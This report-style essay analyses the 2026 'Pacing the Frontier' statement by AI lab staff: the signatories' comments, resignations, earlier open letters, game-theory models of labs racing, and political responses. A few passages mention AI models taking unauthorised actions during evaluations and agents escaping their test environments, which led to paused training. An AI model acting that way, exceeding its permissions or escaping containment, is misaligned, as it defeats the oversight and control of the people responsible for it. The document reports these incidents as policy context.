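The entry "Roon — Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI" uses a pseudonym, but evidently not to hide who signed. It is 29th on the list, among the prominent names, and thezvi included roon among OpenAI's key signatories, alongside its chief scientist. Roon says he signed with his real name, which the organisers replaced with the pseudonym. He didn't say whether they had asked him first. More people would recognise the pseudonym than his legal name, so the change probably made his signature more useful to the organisers.

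### What the commenters wanted

Seventy signatories had commented by the evening of 28 July, and the *Pacing the Frontier* website showed 76 comments a day later. By a rough count, about six of the first 70 wanted a slowdown now or soon, and about 20 asked only for the ability to slow down. Most of the others called more generally for caution, regulation or international cooperation. A few comments don't fit any of these groups, such as the one from Ali Egal of Anthropic, which reads in full "Think of all we love".

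Leo Gao of OpenAI, one of the most alarmed signatories, compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. David Clyde feared the world might not negotiate a slowdown fast enough, and he signed because he thought showing broad agreement was a valuable step towards one. Luke Bennett, a technical manager at Anthropic, saw "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". That claim is too strong, since a delay would also postpone whatever good the technology does. McCoy, who hoped AI would help eliminate death and disease, supported pacing but promised to fight an endless pause.

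Micah Carroll works on preparing for misalignment at OpenAI. He expected that new models, released every couple of weeks, would raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment and leave less and less room for error. He asked for preparation, but not yet for a slowdown or an indefinite ban, because countries can't build trust with each other on short notice.

Jeremy Hadfield didn't think AI was advancing dangerously fast yet, but he called having the option to slow down "a no-brainer". He thought faster AI research could make the pace dangerous over the next couple of years, and he had seen the speed of progress put pressure on labs to cut corners on safety. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, signed even though he thought good outcomes were most likely. He thought the chance of a catastrophe was high enough to justify building safety mechanisms.

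Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google came closest to saying when the option of a coordinated slowdown would no longer be necessary. He wrote that developers can test whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters, and he wanted the option until that changes. Most commenters gave no such condition, though negotiators would eventually need one.

Not everyone used "slow down" in the same sense. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that it meant redirecting more of the industry's effort to safety research, not reducing the pace of research and development. Companies could do this without any of the international mechanisms the statement asked for, at least if they all acted together, but Gao and Clyde would probably consider it far too little.

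Early work would help with some of the signatories' reservations more than others. It could help prevent the botched attempt that Danny Sawyer feared, the concentration of power that worried Luke Drago and the excessive tools that Joshua Achiam hoped to avoid, since a crisis would produce a worse design. It helps less with Joseph Krisciunas's fear that governments would misuse powerful AI, because a government could misuse a carefully designed tool as easily as a hurried one unless the design limited what the government could do. Krisciunas signed because governments also need to understand what is coming.

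Others wanted the state to do much more. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic called for binding regulation immediately, and her concerns included jobs, democratic institutions and the environment. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted to begin with stronger domestic transparency about how companies train frontier models and use them internally, because voters and officials need to see the pace of development before they can make decisions about it. This is a more practical first step than most commenters offered, and it doesn't depend on any other country.

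They also disagreed about who should be in charge. Praneet Rathi of Anthropic saw a crucial role for the elected US government. An anonymous OpenAI employee wanted an effort "not tied to any individual country or organization", and Prakash Murugesan, a research engineer at Meta, preferred a consortium of scientists, engineers and publicly accountable officials. The statement asks the US government to "support" an international effort, a word all three could accept.

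More than a fifth of the comments contain the word "international", but only three mention China. Michael Thiessen of Google wanted to work with China. Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in both countries saw that everyone else also thought "we need to slow this down". Alex Zhao of OpenAI expected an arms race, and recalled that the Manhattan Project carried out its first bomb test even though its scientists had worried about igniting the atmosphere. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the AI companies, because those physicists had calculated before the test that such a fire was practically impossible.

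Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced, though he didn't mention China by name. He insisted that any agreement be enforceable and give no advantage to countries that stayed out. Moore and Thiessen could both be satisfied if China joined an agreement that others could verify. If China refused, Moore would evidently oppose a slowdown, but it is unclear from Thiessen's single sentence whether he would too.

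Ullas Gargi, an engineer at Meta, offered the most hopeful precedent, the treaty that phased out the refrigerants destroying the ozone layer. Under it, nearly every country gave up something useful. But manufacturers could switch to other refrigerants and keep selling air conditioners, whereas a company that gives up building a more capable model has no obvious substitute to sell.

The Decoder headed its account of the comments "The signatories don't actually agree with each other". They do disagree about when to slow down, how, and under whose authority, but none of the 70 rejects the request itself. A signatory may consider a slowdown necessary for survival, or may only want someone to plan it properly in case others insist on one. This difference is easy to miss. Klingner's comment hoped for a moment when everyone could see that everyone else wanted to slow down, but Hadfield and Sawyer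 had signed without wanting a slowdown.

The comments are a poor guide to the views of the 94% of signatories who didn't leave one. Signatories from Meta wrote 20% of the comments but made up under 6% of the signatures, while those from Anthropic wrote 31% of the comments and made up 47% of the signatures. Anonymous signatories hardly commented. Frightened people have a strong reason to write something, and so do people with reservations, who may not want their signatures mistaken for full support. Those who simply found the statement sensible had less reason to comment, so the comments probably make the signatories look more divided than they were.

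### Signatories who resigned

Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee, with no title or comment. Six weeks later, on 8 September, he announced on X that he was resigning. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he was 27, had spent three years as a pretraining researcher, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and was leaving the industry.

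"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote, but he criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. Nolan quoted his view that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. The Next Web stressed that he had not called either company's safety work fake, only inadequate for the pressure it was under. His view is close to the statement's premise that competition stops any company from slowing down alone, but he held the companies responsible for giving in to that competition.

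He also denied that talk of extinction was a marketing stunt. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, and that he said he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good reason to believe he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is right.

Nolan's report the next day included no official response from Anthropic, but two of Coxon's colleagues, both signatories, publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Marks, posting in a personal capacity, wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

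Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of AI. She called the 10% figure close to Hubinger's, but the survey set no deadline and Hubinger was talking about ten years, so he was considerably more worried than the typical respondent.

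Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, after their models took unauthorised actions. These measures address careless testing more than Coxon's concern, which was the race. Dario Amodei's call for companies to slow down, published four days after the resignation, addressed Coxon's concern much more directly, whether or not he meant it as a response.

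David Robinson, who signed as "Safety Systems, OpenAI", had led the writing of the company's safety reports. By early October he had quit too, calling OpenAI's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Its September pause in training and testing its most capable models supports the second claim, but that pause was a response to an agent's escape, and a company with a bad safety culture could also pause after an accident.

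Coxon had asked lab researchers whether they should keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan took this as a call to follow Coxon's lead, but researchers could do what Coxon asked and keep their jobs, as Hubinger and Marks did. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, went further on 8 October in his essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

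Not everyone who quit left the industry. Leike, for example, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, one of the companies that Coxon later accused. People who stay can do things that outsiders can't, such as signing a statement as employees. But if Coxon is right that Anthropic's staff understand the danger and race anyway, more worried employees may not slow a company down.

The effect of a resignation also depends on the job. Before they resigned, Coxon helped make Anthropic's models more capable, and Robinson documented the risks of OpenAI's models. Unless Robinson's successor is equally demanding, the public may learn less about those risks.

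## Why support from executives at rival companies was treated as notable

Much of the early reaction to the statement was about who had signed it. Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that it was "striking" for so many staff from different companies to agree, because the industry has "many bitter rivalries and disagreements". Axios wrote that co-founders and chief scientists were increasingly taking up the campaign for a slowdown, which AI sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres had led at first.

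But rivals had signed letters together before. In May 2023, the chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Of those three, only Anthropic's Dario Amodei is among the signatories of Pacing the Frontier. Judged by how many rival chief executives signed, the 2026 letter was less notable than the 2023 statement.

### Earlier letters about AI

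In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the first of these letters that attracted wide attention. Its signatories wanted a six-month pause in developing more advanced systems. TIME reported that Elon Musk and other prominent technology figures had signed it, but that the most powerful people at the AI companies had not. It also reported that many critics found the proposal implausible.

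Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, persuaded several of those people to sign a statement that asked for much less. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Amodei signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, as did Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail had attracted the lab leaders because it left their options open. That is a little cynical, but a signatory could indeed have carried on as before. Nobody from Meta signed, and its chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, had dismissed warnings about existential risk. In 2026 more than 60 people at Meta signed the Pacing the Frontier letter on the first day, including the company's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

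In June 2024, current and former AI company staff published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). It asked AI companies to commit to not enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, providing an anonymous channel for concerns, supporting open criticism, and not retaliating against people who go public after other channels have failed. Only 13 people signed, 11 of them current or former OpenAI employees. Five still worked at a lab, and only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. He also signed the 2026 letter, as did a Daniel Ziegler at Anthropic who appears to be the former OpenAI employee on the 2024 list. Signing was riskier in 2024 because the letter accused employers of silencing their staff.

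In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe, and public support for it. CyberScoop's *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern* reported more than 700 signatories, and Digital Watch's *AI leaders call for a global pause in superintelligence development* reported more than 850. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also listed Steve Wozniak, Richard Branson, and Prince Harry and Meghan. None of these reports names the head or chief scientist of a leading lab among the signatories.

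The closest precedent for Pacing the Frontier is *We Will Not Be Divided*, the February 2026 letter about the Pentagon's demands. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*, the letter's organisers had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group, and its more than 450 signatories were all verified current employees. They wrote that the government was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". The July signatories described a similar problem, in which each company keeps racing because it expects the others to.

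Rival chief executives also signed a letter on biosecurity in June 2026. On 24 July, 235 companies defended open-weight models in a letter that Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding, although Nvidia's chief executive had rallied support for it. OpenAI joined later, and Anthropic published its own position instead. Competitors' joint support for the open-weight letter is not surprising, because they were asking the government not to interfere with them.

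| Letter | Organiser | Signatories | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Thousands, but not the heads of the leading labs | A six-month pause |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Hundreds, including three rival chief executives | Global priority for the risk, with no specific measure |
| Right to warn, June 2024 | Not stated | 13, including five current lab employees | Four commitments from companies to protect critics |
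| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | More than 850, mostly from outside the labs | A conditional ban |
| *We Will Not Be Divided*, February 2026 | People outside the companies | More than 450 current staff of Google and OpenAI | Refusal of two Pentagon demands |
| Open-weights letter, July 2026 | Microsoft | 235 companies | No new limits on open-weight models |
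| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped | 1,134 on the first day, nearly all current staff | US support for building tools to pace AI |

### What was new in July 2026

The number of current staff who signed was new. On its first day, the statement had about two and a half times as many signatories as *We Will Not Be Divided* had when Engadget reported on it, and they came from four large companies instead of two. This supports Johnston's remark, which was about staff, not executives. But his phrase "such strong consensus" is an overstatement, since only about 4% of employees had signed.

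The subject was also unusual for a letter from inside the companies. Employees had previously asked for the freedom to criticise and for limits on military use of their models, while calls to slow AI development had come mostly from outsiders. In July 2026, the people developing AI asked for a way to limit their own speed. Axios is therefore right about the campaign for a slowdown, but the warnings were not new, as leading figures at the labs had spoken about the dangers of AI since at least 2023.

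The third difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the request in their own names. Each company had called for something similar in June, so this is less of a break than it looks. But because each endorsed the same request as its main rival on the same day, it is harder for either to back away later.

All three differences matter more if signing went against the signatories' interests. Many lab employees own shares in companies whose value depends on staying ahead, and a general slowdown could make those shares worth less. Critics replied that a slowdown might instead protect the leading companies from competition. If so, a signature would be weaker evidence of sincere concern.

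### Common knowledge

John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote in his comment in the first-day copy of *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner of Google also thought coordination depended on common knowledge.

A belief is common knowledge when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, knows that the others know this, and so on. Suppose that most researchers at two labs privately want a way to slow down, but each lab's researchers think the other lab's are happy to race. A confidential survey at each lab would show what its own staff thought but wouldn't correct the misunderstanding between the labs. If both groups sign one public list, each can see the other's names and knows that the other has seen its own.

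The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which warned of extinction, had the same purpose. It was "meant to create common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. By 2026 the focus had moved from the danger to a possible response.

### Two games between rival labs

Whether common knowledge can change what companies do depends on what they stand to gain. Suppose two labs must each choose to pace or race without seeing the other's choice. Each pair of numbers in the table gives Lab A's payoff first, then Lab B's. The numbers are illustrative.

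| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Axios saw the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with two companies, A and B, if B paces, A gets 4 points by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 3 each by pacing.

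A letter does not help them. Let p be the probability, in A's judgement, that B will pace. A's expected payoffs are:

- pacing: 3p
- racing: 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p

Racing is better for A by 1 at every value of p, so A would do better by racing even if the letter convinced A that B was certain to pace.

Enforcement would change this. If inspectors catch a racing lab with probability d and the penalty is F, a lab no longer gains by racing once dF is greater than 1. The signatories asked for "technical and governance tools", and in this game they would need both. Better monitoring of training would raise d, and a law or treaty would impose the penalty.

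Labs that face each other repeatedly have another way out. Suppose that each paces until the other races, and then races for good. A lab that breaks the arrangement gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, whereas one that keeps to it gets 3 every time. If a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, pacing is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. Fairly patient labs could therefore pace without a regulator, but only if each could see what the other had done. Recursive self-improvement makes this less promising. A lab that raced once might gain such a large lead that its rivals could never punish it.

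In the second game, both labs do best by pacing together:

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A lab that expects its rival to race should still race, because 2 is better than 0. But a lab that expects its rival to pace should now pace too. A's expected payoffs are:

- pacing: 4p
- racing: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p

If p is the probability A assigns to B pacing, then pacing is better for A when 4p > 2 + p, or when p is above two thirds. At p = 0.5, pacing is worth 2 and racing 2.5. If a letter raised p to 0.8, pacing would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so A should switch to pacing even without a new law.

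Common knowledge matters here because B has the same threshold. To predict what B will do, A must judge how confident B is about A, which depends on what B thinks A expects. Two labs that both want to pace can still race because neither is sure enough of the other.

A lab that secretly plans to race also wants its rival to pace, because its payoff would then be 3 instead of 2. It therefore has good reason to endorse a letter, and its rivals shouldn't take the endorsement at face value. Signatures from a lab's researchers are somewhat better evidence that it will pace, since the researchers would have to do the racing. Anthropic's decision in September to admit outside evaluators is better evidence still, because the evaluators make it easier to catch the company breaking its word.

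Experts disagree about whether the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond described them as locked into one with each other and, to a lesser extent, with China, in a post reproduced in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving rejected the comparison in the same collection. He thought the situation was so dangerous that no one should be doing capabilities research at a frontier lab, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to stop.

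Irving's argument changes the payoffs. Suppose that each lab that races adds a risk of catastrophe that lowers both labs' payoffs by c. In the first game, racing then beats pacing by 1 − c instead of 1, whatever the other lab does. If c is greater than 1, each lab should pace even if its rival races. Irving acknowledged that his conclusion depends on how great the danger is. thezvi did not think the danger was that great yet, but was much less confident of this than two weeks earlier.

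The labs' behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if others verifiably did the same makes sense in both original games, because a binding agreement to pace beats a race in each. In September, Altman backed Amodei's call for a slowdown on the day it appeared, and Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also indicated support. Labs might react this way in the second game once one of them had moved. But these were only statements, and the summer's security incidents could explain them as well as the letter could.

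### Whether the companies could simply stop

Steven Sinofsky's objection that the companies "could just stop" is correct if Irving is right about the danger. In either of the original games, a lab that stops alone gets 0 while its rival keeps racing. A lab can still slow down alone for a while, as OpenAI did when it paused training after the Hugging Face breach.

David Sacks, who chairs the President's council of science advisers and was the White House AI adviser until March, made a better version of the argument in September. According to Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were the frontier, so they could simply agree with each other not to build superintelligence. An agreement would address the competition between them. But without enforcement it would fail because the companies would face a prisoner's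 dilemma, and it would not bind Google, Meta or anyone in China.

Sacks also thought the companies already had a good reason to be careful, because they would be liable if their products caused serious damage. Liability works well for harms that a company can pay for. It protects too little against a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested, and it is useless against a disaster that leaves nobody to sue.

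### Whether China would wait

Christian Catalini's question about why China would wait is harder for the signatories to answer. Donald Trump made a similar point in political terms in September, when he said "Whoever wins AI, wins" and that he wanted to keep America's lead.

In his post about signing, which thezvi reproduced, Dean Ball of OpenAI thought that coordination could begin with just the United States and China, and that many other countries would follow if those two made a commitment. This would make the negotiation smaller but still include China, its most difficult participant. Hammond wanted to solve the problem between American companies first and deal with China afterwards. His order makes sense, because US officials could hardly ask China to accept inspections that American companies had refused.

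A slowdown by US labs alone could last only as long as their lead. If they were six months ahead, they could spend up to six months on safety before a Chinese lab caught up, assuming that lab kept its pace and didn't learn from US models. Axios wrote that Chinese open-weight models were closing the gap, so the time available for a slowdown was probably getting shorter.

The evidence on whether China would join a slowdown is mixed. Its foreign ministry called Amodei's plan fearmongering, but *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" even with Xi Jinping's position. Catalini's objection is strong against slowing down alone for a long time, but much weaker against building the tools, because an American government that had them could still choose not to use them if China refused to join.

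### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Sacks suspected that the companies had another motive. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) reported that Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to hold back newer rivals. Sacks also told the companies to stop asking the government to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Trump seemed to have the opposite worry, and the two objections conflict, since the same rules can hardly both entrench the leading companies and ruin them. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and concluded that it was all a hoax.

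Which is more likely depends on the rules. If every developer had to pay for expensive tests and approvals, large companies could afford them more easily than start-ups, and Sacks would have a point. A limit on the most advanced models would instead restrict the leaders first, while companies behind them could keep improving until they reached it. The signatories asked for tools without saying which kind of rule the tools would be used for, so the statement neither confirms nor rules out Sacks's suspicion. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI signed despite his own worry about regulatory capture.

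Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. In September Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss certain safety issues, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. On 18 September four consumers brought a class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the plaintiffs built their case almost entirely on public statements and did not claim that the safety concerns were fake. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and they want triple damages and an order ending the alleged agreement.

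The lawsuit makes Sacks's advice look risky, since he had told the companies to agree among themselves without a waiver. It also shows why the signatories took a safer route in July. US law generally protects competitors who petition the government together, even for rules that would limit competition, but gives much less protection to private agreements between them. Hammond suggested a middle option under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision with some protection from antitrust claims. Companies could use such an agreement to share safety practices, report incidents, pay for independent evaluations and enforce coordinated delays.

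By October the companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the request as broad, which doesn't match the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse but also set out a way to organise safety talks until Washington provided better leadership.

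### Whether the wording was too soft

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by contrast, criticised the statement as too mild. He went through it clause by clause and found it decent "by the standards of 2024". He thought the opening, which says that a much better future is "not guaranteed", greatly understated a dispute over whether AI has a 2–20% chance or a more than 90% chance of destroying civilisation. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately.

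He also thought ordinary readers would take the phrase "address emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signatories would take it to mean machines that replace humanity. He saw little use for security measures or oversight once AI systems were rapidly improving themselves. He would have written that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

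thezvi agreed with much of this and preferred Soares's sentence to the original. He defended the statement anyway, because "stop" would have cost it many signatures. In his view the drafters had found the best available trade-off between how much a letter says and how many important people sign it. The ambiguity about risks was deliberate, he thought, and right. He also considered security and oversight necessary even if they weren't sufficient.

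Both men have a point where common knowledge is concerned. More signatures give a lab better evidence of how widely its rivals' staff share a view, but vaguer wording makes that view less clear. Signing a statement that society "may need the option" to slow down gives a rival little reason to expect a slowdown. The wording also hides strong opinions. Drake Thomas, a signatory at Anthropic, thought there was roughly a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse. He endorsed the text but would have preferred a more alarming tone. A blunter statement would have represented him better but would probably have lost the signatures of colleagues who thought the current pace was safe.

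Tim Fist, a technology policy researcher, criticized the signatories for not saying what form an intervention should take or giving evidence that would convince lawmakers. He suggested starting with transparency, more expertise in government and better enforcement of chip export controls. thezvi liked these ideas but thought including such details in the statement would have been a serious mistake. That is probably true of a text that needed a thousand signatures, but omitting the details left officials with no specific proposal to accept or reject.

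### How officials responded

mtslive's *7/28* reported that Altman had meetings planned with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Senator Mark Warner in the week of the statement. The White House does not appear to have answered the signatories directly. In August it finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it had not published the document. Outsiders therefore can't judge the framework. Testing is related to the work on monitoring model releases that the signatories wanted to build on, but it doesn't give anyone a way to slow development.

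Some members of Congress were quicker. On 4 August Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the letter. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), he connected it with recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments, and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road". The signatories had asked for the ability to pause AI development, without calling for a pause. That month Senator Bernie Sanders used the letter to go further. He wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg that their own top scientists had called for a "pause button", and told them to pause AI development now.

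On 3 September, five state lawmakers who sponsored AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California also called on all frontier labs to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, wanted the labs to negotiate it jointly and let third parties verify it. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and wanted the labs to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capabilities.

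After lab employees asked the government for help in July, Bores and other legislators asked the labs to begin without waiting for it, explaining that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They said their framework was not meant to replace laws or international agreements. Verification would help with the trust problem in the second game. A penalty for labs that cheated would matter in the first game, but the lawmakers proposed none. They also did not mention antitrust law, and the class action two weeks later showed how serious that omission was.

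Trump rejected a slowdown soon after Amodei's essay of 12 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, cited the July letter as evidence that the idea had broad support in the industry. Trump acknowledged that "we can put guardrails" but said "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen. According to Garekar, he also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president". However, his administration had used export controls in June to block two Anthropic models, so it was willing to restrict particular models when it saw a threat to national security.

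Trump was responding to the chief executives' call to slow down, which went further than the July request. His administration does not appear to have distinguished between the two. When it dismissed the antitrust exemption as "moat-digging" in October, it had shown no sign of starting the international effort the signatories wanted.
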